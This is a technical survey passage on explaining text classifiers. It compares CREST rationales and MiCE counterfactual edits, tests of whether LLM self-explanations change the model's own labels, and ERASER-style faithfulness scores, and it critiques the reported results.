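CREST's edits were clearly better than MiCE's on film reviews and as good as people's on the short inference pairs. But the study used a fixed 50% mask, which leaves out the search for small edits that is the point of MiCE, so it provides little evidence about MiCE as Ross and colleagues designed it.

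The ratings also cast doubt on perplexity, which Treviso and colleagues used as an automatic measure of fluency. Perplexity is low when a language model can easily predict each next word. CREST's edits with the 50% budget had a perplexity of 50.7, compared with 72.9 for the human edits and 66.5 for the original reviews. By this measure, CREST's edits were more fluent than the reviews people wrote, but the raters found them much less natural. Stock phrases such as "a waste of time" are easy to predict, which may explain the low perplexity.

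Nguyen and colleagues later tested both systems on a BERT classifier that neither had used before. They ran MiCE with its search and had GPT-3.5 rate grammar, cohesion and fluency on a scale from 1 to 5. The distance is the number of tokens changed in edits that flipped the label:

| Edits by | IMDB flip rate | IMDB distance | IMDB text quality | SNLI flip rate | SNLI text quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
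| CREST | 71% | 70.5 | 2.27 | 39% | 2.72 |
| MiCE | 100% | 38.5 | 2.77 | 85% | 3.33 |
| Llama 2 with a simple prompt | 70% | 73.9 | 3.14 | 39% | 3.63 |
| Crowd workers | 85% | 25.0 | 2.93 | 75% | 3.58 |

Here MiCE did better than CREST on text quality too, whereas CREST did better in the human study. The raters and settings differ, so neither result establishes which system produces better text.

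Comparing the flip rates is unfair to CREST, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. MiCE used the BERT classifier during its search, whereas CREST relied on its own T5 model and had no access to BERT. The crowd workers had no access to BERT either, and their edits changed its prediction for only 85% of the film reviews. Still, anyone who wants to explain a particular classifier needs edits that change its prediction. CREST starts from the rationale of a different model, which may depend on different words.

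### Training on pairs of texts

The second half of CREST trains a new SPECTRA rationalizer on each original text paired with its edit, whereas ordinary data augmentation would treat the two as unrelated examples. CREST also trains the new selector on which words to keep in each text.

For the original text, the target is the mask z\* that the first rationalizer chose. For the edit, the target z̃\* marks every word that the editor inserted or substituted. In the worked example, the targets mark "great" and "superb" in the original, and "dull", "far", "too" and "loud" in the edit.

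The edit has twice as many target words as the original. The program therefore multiplies the edit's budget by 4/2, raising it from 30% to 60%. Otherwise, a limit meant for the original text could stop the selector from keeping all the rewritten words.

With z and z̃ for the masks that the new selector produces, the loss is

prediction loss on the original + α · prediction loss on the edit + λ · (‖z − z\*‖² + ‖z̃ − z̃\*‖²)

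Both prediction losses are cross-entropies, the first against the true label and the second against the contrast label. The bracket sums the squared differences between each mask and its target, so a word wrongly kept or dropped adds 1, and a word kept at half strength adds 0.25.

Suppose the new selector keeps "great" and "score" in the original, and only "dull" and "loud" in the edit. Each mask then differs from its target in two places. The table works out the loss with invented probabilities and the weights for film reviews, α = 0.01 and λ = 0.001:

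| Term | Result | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | "positive" has a probability of 0.90 | 0.105 | 1 | 0.105 |
| Edited text | "negative" has a probability of 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Masks | four words differ from the targets | 4 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

The total is 0.114, and most of it comes from the original text. In a full-length review, the masks can differ in dozens of places, so the penalty matters more than here. For the inference pairs, Treviso and colleagues set λ to 0.1, which would raise the penalty for the same four words to 0.4, more than the other two terms combined.

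The penalty that Treviso and colleagues call "agreement regularization" compares each new mask with a fixed target, not with the other mask. The two masks agree only because the editor wrote its new words where the first rationalizer had removed the old ones. The first rationalizer and the editor supply the targets, so the new selector also learns to repeat the first rationalizer's mistakes. If the first rationalizer had selected "score" instead of "superb", the penalty would favour "score".

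### Forward and counterfactual simulability

Simulability is how well an explanation lets someone reproduce or anticipate a model's behaviour. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) describes two tests with people:

- In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output.
- In counterfactual simulation, the person also receives the output and has to say what must change in the input to get a different one.

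CREST's versions of both tests use programs instead of people. Forward simulability comes from *The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020), which treats an explanation as a message to a layperson. The layperson is a simple linear classifier that receives the selected words without their order. If it gives the same label as the rationalizer for 92 texts out of 100, forward simulability is 92%. Treviso and Martins kept the layperson simple because a more powerful model might do well even with bad explanations.

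A selector can pass this test by using a code. For example, if it keeps a full stop only in positive reviews, the linear classifier can learn the code as easily as the predictor did, and the score will be high. Treviso and Martins faced this problem when they trained an explainer and a layperson together, so they banned very common words from the messages and hid the classifier's prediction from the explainer part of the time.

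For counterfactual simulability, the program masks the rationale, has an editor refill the gaps for the contrast label, and counts how often the prediction changes. With C for the rationalizer's prediction and x̃ for the refilled text, the score is

(number of texts with C(x̃) ≠ C(x)) / (number of texts)

This is the flip rate of edits that change only the rationale. It favours change sets over sufficient sets. For example, if either "great" or "superb" is enough for a positive label and a text contains both, the rationale "great" is sufficient but fails the test, because "superb" keeps the label positive. A rationale with both words passes.

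Other researchers use the same term for tests in which someone does make a prediction. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), people predict a model's output on a changed input. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) counts how often such predictions, made from the model's own explanation, match its output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has a predictor guess once without the explanation and once with it, so that any improvement comes from the explanation. A CREST score of 86% therefore can't be compared with scores from these tests.

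### What agreement training gained

Treviso and colleagues compared four ways of training the new rationalizer. The table gives overlap with human marks, where 1 is perfect, and both kinds of simulability in percent, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Task and measure | Original texts only | Human edits added | CREST edits added | CREST edits with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: overlap | 0.673 (0.02) | 0.672 (0.04) | 0.676 (0.01) | 0.690 (0.02) |
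| Sentiment: forward | 91.7 (0.9) | 91.4 (1.5) | 91.7 (0.6) | 91.9 (0.8) |
| Sentiment: counterfactual | 81.2 (2.8) | 80.5 (4.2) | 84.5 (1.1) | 86.4 (1.6) |
| Inference: overlap | 0.774 (0.00) | 0.774 (0.01) | 0.778 (0.00) | 0.781 (0.00) |
| Inference: forward | 59.3 (0.4) | 59.5 (0.9) | 59.5 (0.1) | 59.3 (0.2) |
| Inference: counterfactual | 70.0 (0.4) | 69.9 (0.6) | 70.8 (0.5) | 70.7 (0.3) |

Counterfactual simulability on sentiment was the only measure that improved by much more than the variation between runs, and almost two thirds of that gain came from adding the edits without any penalty. Agreement training improved overlap with human marks only slightly, although Treviso and colleagues write that it beat the other approaches "by a large margin". On sentiment, the gain over training on the original texts is 0.017, which is smaller than the standard deviation. On inference it is 0.007,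 with little variation between runs, so it may be real but hardly matters in practice.

The comparison with human edits is uneven because the human edits of film reviews added 8% to the training data, while CREST doubled the data by generating one edit for every review.

The effects on accuracy were mixed. The table gives averages over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets. "Revised" test sets contain texts that people edited to fit another label, and Yelp reviews come from a different source than the training data:

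| Test set | Original texts only | CREST edits added | CREST edits with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 91.1 (0.3) | 90.8 (0.2) | 91.2 (0.5) |
| Revised IMDB | 91.4 (0.8) | 91.6 (1.3) | 92.9 (0.5) |
| Yelp | 88.5 (0.7) | 89.1 (0.5) | 89.3 (0.7) |
| Hard SNLI | 73.7 (0.2) | 74.7 (1.1) | 75.5 (1.3) |
| Revised SNLI | 71.1 (0.8) | 71.6 (0.8) | 67.0 (1.3) |

On all seven sentiment test sets, agreement training had slightly higher average accuracy than training on original texts. Much of this gain may come from the edits alone. When Treviso and colleagues trained without the agreement penalty and added just enough filtered edits to enlarge the training data by 4%, accuracy on Yelp reached 89.8%. Across the four outside sources of reviews, this simpler method did about as well as agreement training.

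Accuracy on revised SNLI fell from 71.1% to 67.0%, the largest change in the table and well outside the variation between runs. Adding the same edits without a penalty didn't lower accuracy, so the penalty must be the cause. Filtering out invalid edits didn't help, as accuracy was then 66.8%. Treviso and colleagues don't comment on the fall.

One possible cause is that people revised both premises and hypotheses for this test set, while every CREST edit printed in the paper changes the hypothesis. A selector that learns to keep the words CREST would rewrite may therefore miss a decisive change in the premise. The penalty was also a hundred times heavier on SNLI than on film reviews. Treviso and colleagues chose its weight by accuracy on ordinary validation data, which wouldn't have revealed the damage.

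### Whether CREST unites the two explanations

Treviso and colleagues claim that CREST links rationales and counterfactuals. It shows that rationales can be used to produce counterfactuals, but a valid edit doesn't necessarily explain the rationalizer, because the rationalizer's own prediction may stay the same.

The filter discards edits that the first rationalizer's predictor doesn't assign to the contrast label, which gives some idea of how often edits fail in this way. About 85% of the edits for the IMDB training reviews passed, so roughly 15% did not change the prediction of the model whose rationale they came from. With the smaller budget, filtering raised validity on IMDB from 75.82% to 86.36%. The judge therefore found about one in seven of the remaining edits invalid, although the rationalizer had assigned them the right label. Like the "soundtrack" edit, these may reveal flaws in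 what the rationalizer learned.

CREST is also limited because its editor can rewrite only the rationale. The rationale and the edit therefore always cover the same parts of the text, so their agreement isn't evidence that those parts are the right ones. In the earlier example, the selector kept "great", although only replacing "superb" could change the label. CREST would replace "great", the label would stay positive, and CREST would never try replacing "superb". A search over the whole text could find that change and show that the rationale had left out the word responsible for it.

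The gain in counterfactual simulability is partly circular as well. During training, the new rationalizer learns to give edited texts their contrast label and to select the words that an editor rewrites. The test then masks the words the rationalizer selects, has an editor rewrite them and checks whether the prediction changes. If the same editor wrote the training edits, which seems likely, the score measures how well the rationalizer has learned its training task. This is still useful on new reviews, since anyone who replaces the highlighted words will usually see the label change. Edits by people or by a different system would better test whether the rationales had improved.

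Overlap with human marks doesn't have this problem, because the penalty didn't use those marks. But on this measure, the gain for sentiment was within the variation between runs.

### Selecting and editing after CREST

Choosing words first and then replacing them is still a common design. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024) classes such methods as "identify-and-then-generate". They differ mainly in whether they pick words by importance scores, pick them by word statistics, or allow any word to change.

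*FitCF* uses a large language model as the editor, but still gets the important words from a BERT classifier. These words led to better edits than those selected by the language model. The system also checks whether each edit changes the label, which CREST does only as an optional filter. Removing this check lowered the flip rate on both datasets.

Choosing the key words before editing a text doesn't always make the edit more faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* found that when language models named the key words first, their edits were closer to the original and matched human annotations better, but changed the model's own prediction less often.

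## Language models asked for rationales and counterfactuals of their own decisions

A large language model can perform every task in CREST: classify a review, list the words that mattered and rewrite the review to fit another label. Anyone can therefore ask it to explain its own decision, without needing gradients, masks or a separate editor.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, check these explanations in three steps:

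1. The model classifies a text.
2. In a new session, it receives the text again and has to edit it as little as possible so that the contrast label applies.
3. In another new session, it classifies the edited text. The edit passes if the answer is the contrast label.

A model might label "The acting is great and the score is superb" positive, replace "great" with "dull" and "superb" with "forgettable", and then label the result negative. The share of edits that change the model's label is the flip rate, though papers on this test call it "faithfulness" or "validity".

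Unlike the predictor in a selective rationalizer, a language model that lists "great" as its reason has read all nine words. The list is more text that the model generates, and nothing forces the model to base its decision on the words it lists or to ignore the others.

Madsen and colleagues note that the same weights produce both the label and the edit, so when writing the edit, the model could in principle draw on whatever determined the label. But an edit can change the model's label even if the model does not do this. If the model imitates people both when it labels reviews and when it rewrites them, its labels and rewrites will usually agree. For example, replacing "great" and "superb" with criticism would change the answer of almost any competent classifier.

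### Why the last step needs a fresh prompt

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on tasks that included arithmetic. In one problem, a box holds 2 pounds of jelly beans, brownies triple the weight, another 2 pounds of jelly beans go in, and gummy worms double the total. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters correctly answered 16. When told to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, it changed the first 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, but the model answered 26 when given it in a fresh prompt.

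Models often gave the number they had been aiming for when the earlier messages were still in the prompt. On arithmetic, the flip rate rose from 0% in a fresh prompt to 86% with the earlier messages for Mistral Small 24B, and from 6% to 85% for Gemma 2 27B. The new problems were the same in both conditions, so the earlier messages must have influenced the answers. Earlier messages can also lower the flip rate. For a 32B DeepSeek-R1 model on single-sentence film reviews, it was 92% in a fresh prompt and 54% with the earlier messages.

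### What a passed test leaves open

The test doesn't measure how much of the text the model changed. One review in Madsen and colleagues' examples complains that a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly seems to be set in America and gives him an Irish accent. Although told to make as few edits as possible, Llama 2 70B rewrote nearly the whole review and called the film a must-see, and the edit still passed. With a differently worded prompt, the model kept more of the sentences but also swapped "America" and "Australia", a change that probably had nothing to do with the label.

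Madsen and colleagues also tested lists of important words. A program replaces the listed words with a redaction mark. The model then classifies what is left and may answer "unknown", in which case the list passes. In a third version, the model does the redacting instead of the program.

These lists differ in purpose from selective rationales. The prompt asks for the words whose removal would make the sentiment impossible to determine, so the list for the example review has to include both "great" and "superb". A pass is also ambiguous, since a model might answer "unknown" merely because many words are redacted.

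No form of explanation was reliable across models and tasks. On film reviews, edits worked best for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral 7B and redactions for Falcon 40B. For Llama 2 70B, edits worked only on film reviews, while word lists worked only on an entailment task and on simple stories about where people are. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) still uses the same three forms of explanation and uses mostly the same kind of check.

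### Edits that overshoot and edits that fall short

Film reviews have too many possible edits for anyone to confirm which successful one is the smallest. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using small tables of facts, which they turned into sentences for the models to read. The three tasks were:

- whether a person earns more than $50,000, given age and education (1,920 combinations)
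- whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, given its area and the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 combinations)
- whether a patient has heart disease, given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 combinations)

They had each model classify every combination. This showed exactly where its answer changed and which change would have been the smallest.

To measure a change, they divided the difference in each feature by that feature's full range and averaged the results. The excess distance is the size of the model's edit minus the size of the smallest edit that flips the answer. Here is an invented example, with the difference as a share of the range in brackets:

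| Feature | Original house | Smallest edit that flips the answer | Model's edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area in square feet | 3,000 | 4,500 (0.16) | 10,000 (0.74) |
| Bedrooms | 3 | 3 (0) | 5 (0.50) |
| Bathrooms | 2 | 2 (0) | 4 (0.67) |
| Floors | 2 | 2 (0) | 4 (0.67) |
| Average | – | 0.04 | 0.64 |

The excess distance is 0.60. The edit flips the answer but reveals almost nothing about the model's decision boundary. Such edits were common. When OpenAI's o3 had to make a house expensive enough, it chose the largest house in the data, the one in the last column, in 46% of cases.

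Besides o3, the study covered GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and two DeepSeek-R1 models. One prompt simply asked for a revision that would change the answer. The other asked for the smallest such revision and explained how to measure it. The table gives averages over the seven models:

| Task and prompt | Flip rate | Excess distance of edits that flipped | Smallest edit found |
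|---|---|---|---|
| Income, plain | 97% | 0.13 | 8.5% |
| Income, smallest edit | 36% | 0.02 | 18.1% |
| House price, plain | 96% | 0.36 | 0.0% |
| House price, smallest edit | 20% | 0.03 | 12.4% |
| Heart disease, plain | 98% | 0.36 | 0.1% |
| Heart disease, smallest edit | 27% | 0.02 | 14.4% |

Asking for the smallest edit made most edits too small to change the answer. The low excess distances in these rows are misleading because they exclude the edits that failed. Small edits tend to succeed only when the original text is already close to the point where the answer changes.

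Mayne and colleagues looked for simpler causes. Poor arithmetic is not enough to explain the results, since in a separate test o3 always picked the closest of four houses and the DeepSeek-R1 models did so at least 98% of the time. Unstable answers don't explain them either, because 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed edits on the income question failed under all 50 rewordings.

Mayne and colleagues read 30 of the reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote before giving its edits. The model never tried to predict its own answer in these texts, and it often referred to the classifier as if it were some other system. Explicitly telling the model to predict its own answer for at least five candidate edits raised the share of edits that flipped its answer only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The researchers suggest that models lack this ability because training doesn't reward them for predicting their own answers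 in a separate session.

MiCE tests its edits on the classifier and searches again, whereas these models had to submit a single untested edit. A program could collect several edits from a model, have the model classify each one in a fresh prompt, and keep the smallest edit that changes its decision. That would give a better counterfactual, but the improvement would come from the search rather than from the model's account of itself.

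It is unclear how far the results apply to reviews. With house prices, the answer changes at a numerical threshold that a model can easily miss by one step, while an edit that turns praise into criticism usually makes a review's new label clear. Mayne and colleagues expect richer inputs to be harder. They are probably right about finding the smallest edit, but film reviews may be easier when the edit only has to flip the answer.

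### Larger models flip their own answers more often

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas and colleagues ran the test on ten open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They used film reviews and e-SNLI, a version of the premise–hypothesis pairs in which people marked the words that justify the label. For e-SNLI, the task was only to determine whether the premise entailed the hypothesis.

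Each doubling in model size was associated with a flip rate about 12 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 9 to 15). Averaged over three kinds of prompt, the rate on film reviews rose from 4% for Llama 1B to 89% for Llama 70B. This trend describes the whole range of model sizes and does not justify extrapolation. With a plain prompt, going from Qwen 32B to 72B raised the flip rate on film reviews from 92.0% to 94.0% and lowered it on e-SNLI from 94.7% to 93.7%.

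Most of the results from Dehghanighobadi and colleagues contradict their statement that smaller models tend to do better. On film-review sentences, the larger model had the higher flip rate in all three families they tested at two sizes. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success at making edits that were both small and effective. Larger models may be better at changing a verdict without being better at finding the smallest edit that changes it.

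Kalyvas and colleagues also measured whether the edits fell on the words that people had marked. They aligned each edit with the original and counted every replacement, deletion and insertion:

evidence precision = (changes inside marked passages) / (all changes)

If a person marked "great" and "superb", and a model replaced both words and changed "acting" to "script", its precision would be 2/3, or 0.67. The score doesn't fall if the model leaves some marked words unchanged, because a small edit doesn't have to change all of them.

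For the largest model in each family, precision averaged between 0.50 and 0.59 across the two tasks. The smallest models scored between 0.26 and 0.34. So even the best models made about 40% to 50% of their changes outside the marked passages. Random changes would also hit some marked text, so how poor these scores are depends partly on how much of the text people marked. Human marks are also an imperfect guide to which parts of the text a model uses.

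### Naming the words first

One of the three prompts imitates a rationalizer. The model first lists the words that caused the label and then edits the text by changing only words from that list. In the paper's illustration, the review reads "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." The model lists "dull", "predictable", "failed" and "engage". It replaces the first three, so three of the review's 11 words change and the film now "managed to engage the audience". The plain prompt's version also replaces the whole ending with "pleasantly surprising", for a total of seven changes.

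Naming words first gave the highest evidence precision in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and the closest edits in 15 as well. The paper's finding that it also lowers the flip rate needs qualifying, as the full results show:

| Model | Film reviews, plain | Film reviews, words first | e-SNLI, plain | e-SNLI, words first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.0% | 3.5% | 22.4% | 10.8% |
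| Llama 3B | 43.7% | 46.2% | 20.7% | 24.8% |
| Llama 8B | 79.9% | 93.5% | 64.8% | 64.3% |
| Llama 70B | 82.4% | 89.4% | 87.2% | 87.3% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 16.6% | 11.6% | 52.8% | 55.4% |
| Qwen 3B | 21.6% | 28.6% | 55.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 64.8% | 80.9% | 80.0% | 85.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 80.9% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 32B | 92.0% | 82.4% | 94.7% | 90.3% |
| Qwen 72B | 94.0% | 82.9% | 93.7% | 92.0% |

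Naming words first beat the plain prompt in 11 of the 20 comparisons and lost in nine. The average flip rate was 62.9% with the words named first and 61.8% with the plain prompt, so this comparison doesn't show a general loss of faithfulness. A third prompt, which kept the original classification in view while the model wrote its edit, had a higher average of 65.4%.

Naming words first consistently lowered the flip rate of the three largest Qwen models on both tasks. The drop was clearest for Qwen 32B. On film reviews, its edits fell more often on words that people consider important, which raised its evidence precision from 0.43 to 0.60. But the edits changed its answer less often, and its flip rate fell by almost ten points.

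The difference between sufficient sets and change sets could explain this. The words a model lists may be enough for the label, but replacing only those words can leave other praise in place. The plain prompt lets the model change anything, including evidence it would not have listed.

The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because the prompt changes two things at once. It makes the model list words and forbids it to edit any others. A prompt that required the list but allowed free editing would separate the two effects.

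Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tried a similar prompt. On film-review sentences, naming the rationale first lowered the flip rate for six of the seven models, for example from 99% to 86% for Gemma 2 27B. On premise–hypothesis pairs, it lowered the rate for four models and raised it for three, including Gemma 2 27B, whose rate rose from 23% to 72%. Together, the two studies show that success at naming plausible words and success at changing an answer poorly predict each other.

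### Using an edit to choose the words

The counterfactual can also come before the rationale. In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had a model write a counterfactual edit, then use both versions to name the most important words in the original. If the edit didn't flip the label, they prompted the model for the words directly.

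The score for the words is close to CREST's counterfactual simulability, except that the explained model itself refills the masked gaps. The table compares naming words directly with naming them after seeing an edit:

| Reviews and number of words named | Llama 3 70B, directly | Llama 3 70B, after an edit | GPT-4o, directly | GPT-4o, after an edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon sentences, 1 word | 82% | 82% | 69% | 69% |
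| Film-review sentences, 1 word | 70% | 71% | 62% | 69% |
| Film-review sentences, 2 words | 82% | 90% | 77% | 82% |
| IMDB reviews, 3 words | 65% | 70% | 44% | 46% |
| IMDB reviews, 5 words | 72% | 75% | 68% | 70% |

Seeing an edit never worsened the score, but improved it by at most eight points. Each dataset had only 100 reviews, so a two-point difference is two reviews. In a second version, the model named words, wrote an edit and then revised its list. This gave similar gains on film reviews but sometimes did worse than direct questioning on the short Amazon sentences.

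The score also favours the method, because it rewards finding words whose replacement flips the label, and an edit that has already flipped the label points to such words. The results suggest that an edit helps a model find part of a change set, but don't show that the listed words would be enough to produce the original label.

### Explanations that help someone predict

An explanation in ordinary sentences can be useful even if it doesn't identify the right words. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. A judge saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to an altered version ("Do all birds fly?" might become "Do some birds fly?"), first without the model's explanation and then with it.

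Explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B raised the accuracy of a weaker language-model judge by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15. In a smaller study of 50 questions, people also predicted better when given GPT-4's explanations.

Part of the judges' gain may come from guessing more often. Without explanations, the weaker judge was right only 40.5% of the time on one type of altered question, below the 50% expected from random guessing on yes-or-no questions. It could apparently decline to answer, and Hong and Roth seem to count that against its overall accuracy.

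None of these studies asked the leading models of 2026 to edit an input so that their own decision would change. The film-review results come mostly from older open models, and the newest systems in Mayne and colleagues' tests date from early 2025. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) covers more recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and reports that their explanations help predict their behaviour. Its altered inputs are real records from existing datasets that differ from the original in a few features, so the models don't have to find a change that would flip their own answer.

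## How rationales and edits are scored, and why the scores conflict

Nobody can directly observe which words a classifier relied on, so researchers score explanations with indirect tests. Sun notes that these tests rest on different assumptions, and that conclusions about faithfulness can therefore vary between tasks and models. Most tests ask one of four questions. The table applies them to "The acting is great and the score is superb", with "great" as the selected word:

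| Question | What the tester uses | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the word enough? | great | The label stays the same |
| Does the classifier need it? | The acting is and the score is superb | The label becomes much less probable |
| Would another word change the label? | The acting is dull and the score is superb | The label changes |
| Would people choose it? | A person's marks on "great" and "superb" | The selected and marked words overlap |

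If either word of praise is enough to keep the label positive, "great" passes when the tester keeps only that word and fails when the tester removes or replaces it. Measured against the human marks, "great" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67.

### The two ERASER scores

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gathered seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label. They also proposed two scores for faithfulness. For a predicted label y, these are

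keep-only drop = p(y | full text) − p(y | rationale alone)

removal drop = p(y | full text) − p(y | text without the rationale)

A good rationale has a small keep-only drop and a large removal drop, as in the tests of MaRC and RTP. The paper calls these scores "sufficiency" and "comprehensiveness", so a low sufficiency score is good. The keep-only drop is measured on a single altered text, whereas the strict definition of a sufficient set covers every possible replacement.

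Here are the scores for two rationales of the example review, with invented probabilities:

| Rationale | Full text | Rationale alone | Rationale removed | Keep-only drop | Removal drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| great, superb | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

The rationale "great" does well on the keep-only test and badly on the removal test, although it is a valid sufficient set. Removing it lowers the classifier's confidence only slightly because "superb" is still in the text. The removal test rewards a rationale for containing all the evidence, which a short rationale isn't meant to do.

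The scores can also conflict the other way round. In "The film is not bad", removing "not" leaves "The film is bad", so the removal drop is large. But a classifier given only "not" has little evidence about the film, so the keep-only drop is large too.

A rationale that contains the whole review does well on both tests, so comparisons are fair only between rationales of similar length. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues test the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and average the results.

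*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* proposes searching for one set that satisfies both demands. The search minimizes

α · (distance from the original output when the set is kept) + (1 − α) · (distance from the baseline when the set is removed)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much each demand counts. With room for two words, this favours "great" and "superb" together. With room for only one, no choice can do well on both parts.

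### When the scores rank methods differently

DeYoung and colleagues compared three ways of scoring words for the same classifier, along with random scores. The match with human marks is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when the marked words rank near the top:

| Dataset and method | Match with human marks | Keep-only drop | Removal drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: attention | 0.417 | 0.097 | 0.129 |
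| Film reviews: gradients | 0.385 | 0.112 | 0.142 |
| Film reviews: LIME | 0.280 | 0.093 | 0.187 |
| Film reviews: random | 0.259 | 0.330 | 0.058 |
| e-SNLI: attention | 0.395 | 0.583 | 0.105 |
| e-SNLI: gradients | 0.416 | 0.472 | 0.180 |
| e-SNLI: LIME | 0.513 | 0.389 | 0.437 |
| e-SNLI: random | 0.357 | 0.487 | 0.081 |

On film reviews, attention agrees best with people, but LIME does better on both drops. On e-SNLI, LIME is best by every measure, and the words that attention ranks highest preserve the prediction less well than random words do. Attention matches human marks best on five of the seven datasets, while LIME has the best score for each kind of drop on six. A developer who chose a method by its agreement with people would therefore usually pick attention, which usually gives the less faithful explanation by these scores.

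DeYoung and colleagues did not calculate the drops for selective rationalizers, which they consider "inherently faithful" because the predictor receives only the selected words. We would learn little from applying the keep-only test to such a model, because passing the rationale to the predictor again gives the same output, but the selector's influence remains untested.

### Texts with missing words

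Classifiers rarely see texts like "The acting is and the score is superb" during training. An older objection is that a tester therefore can't tell whether a drop in confidence comes from the missing information or from the strangeness of the text. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find this objection too weak. They argue that, for a particular trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the drop.

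Their own objection is that the score then depends on things people don't expect an explanation to reflect. They imagine a BERT model that has learned to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. To measure a word's importance, a tester replaces it with BERT's mask token, a placeholder for a missing word. The training data for this task never included a lone mask token, so the model's output for one depends largely on its starting weights and training settings.

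Suppose two training runs each produce a model that gives "great" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If the first model gives the placeholder 0.50 and the second gives it 0.90, the importance of "great" is 0.45 in the first and only 0.05 in the second, even though both models learned the same thing about "great".

Hase and colleagues tested five ways of removing words, using BERT and RoBERTa models trained from ten random starting points. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured how much accuracy fell. Replacing words with a placeholder and making the network ignore their positions reduced accuracy the least. On film-review sentences, replacing words with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the placeholder did.

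To fix this, they also train the classifier on incomplete texts. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets and raised it by up to 22.9 points on incomplete ones.

Training on incomplete texts also changed the scores. In one experiment, a program tried random sets of words from SNLI texts and kept the set with the best score. For ordinary models, the average keep-only drop was −1.5 percentage points, which means the classifier was more confident about the best fragment than about the full text. For models trained on incomplete texts, the drop was 15.4 points. Some of the rationales for ordinary models had therefore scored well because those classifiers react erratically to fragments.

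The remedy requires access to training and produces a different classifier, so it can't repair the scores of a model already in use. The keep-only test is less of a problem for the predictor in a selective rationalizer, because that predictor was trained on fragments. The words that the selector leaves out may still differ from its training inputs.

### Replacing words instead of removing them

An editor can avoid the gap by writing an ordinary sentence such as "The acting is dull and the score is superb". But the result then depends on which replacement word the editor chooses. If the editor writes "fine" instead of "dull", the probability of "positive" may hardly change, and a tester might conclude that the word in that position doesn't matter.

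An editor that aims for the contrast label can also exaggerate a word's importance. Suppose the tester masks both occurrences of "is", and the editor writes "The acting isn't great and the score isn't superb". The label changes, although "is" was never evidence for a positive label. The change shows that the prediction depends on which words fill those positions, but it doesn't show that the original words supported the prediction.

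Averaging over many replacements reduces the influence of any single choice. Hase and colleagues tested this method with a language model filling the gaps, and its accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best removal method. One likely reason is that a language model asked to restore most of a sentence can easily change its meaning, so fluent text doesn't guarantee a fair test.

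The editor's training also affects which edits it produces. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) discusses Polyjuice, a version of GPT-2 trained on existing collections of counterfactual edits. Polyjuice generates edits without using the classifier, and a filter then keeps those that change the prediction most. The survey questions whether such edits reflect the classifier's behaviour. MiCE's edits are more closely tied to the classifier because MiCE uses it during the search, but the editor still determines which replacements the classifier evaluates.

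### What agreement with people can establish

Jacovi and Goldberg give two reasons for keeping human marks out of tests of faithfulness. People who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the classifier and wouldn't need the explanation. Marks also show the evidence for the correct label, but an explanation must work for wrong predictions too.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* calls pursuing plausibility an ethical issue. People explain things for several purposes, including teaching, assigning blame and persuading. A method that optimizes only for plausibility serves to persuade users, whether or not the classifier deserves their trust.

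The reliability of human marks also varies. In the ERASER data, agreement between people, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.62 on questions about Wikipedia passages to 0.85 on fact-checking. Some of the original annotators had marked enough evidence to support the label but not all of it, so a model could lose points for choosing "superb" when the annotator had marked only "great". DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected more complete marks for some of the test texts.

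Another disagreement is about how much context a rationale should include. Brinner and Zarrieß argue that it should contain the words around "good" even when none of them changes its meaning, because a reader needs them to confirm that no "not" comes before it. But removing those words may barely change a classifier's score.

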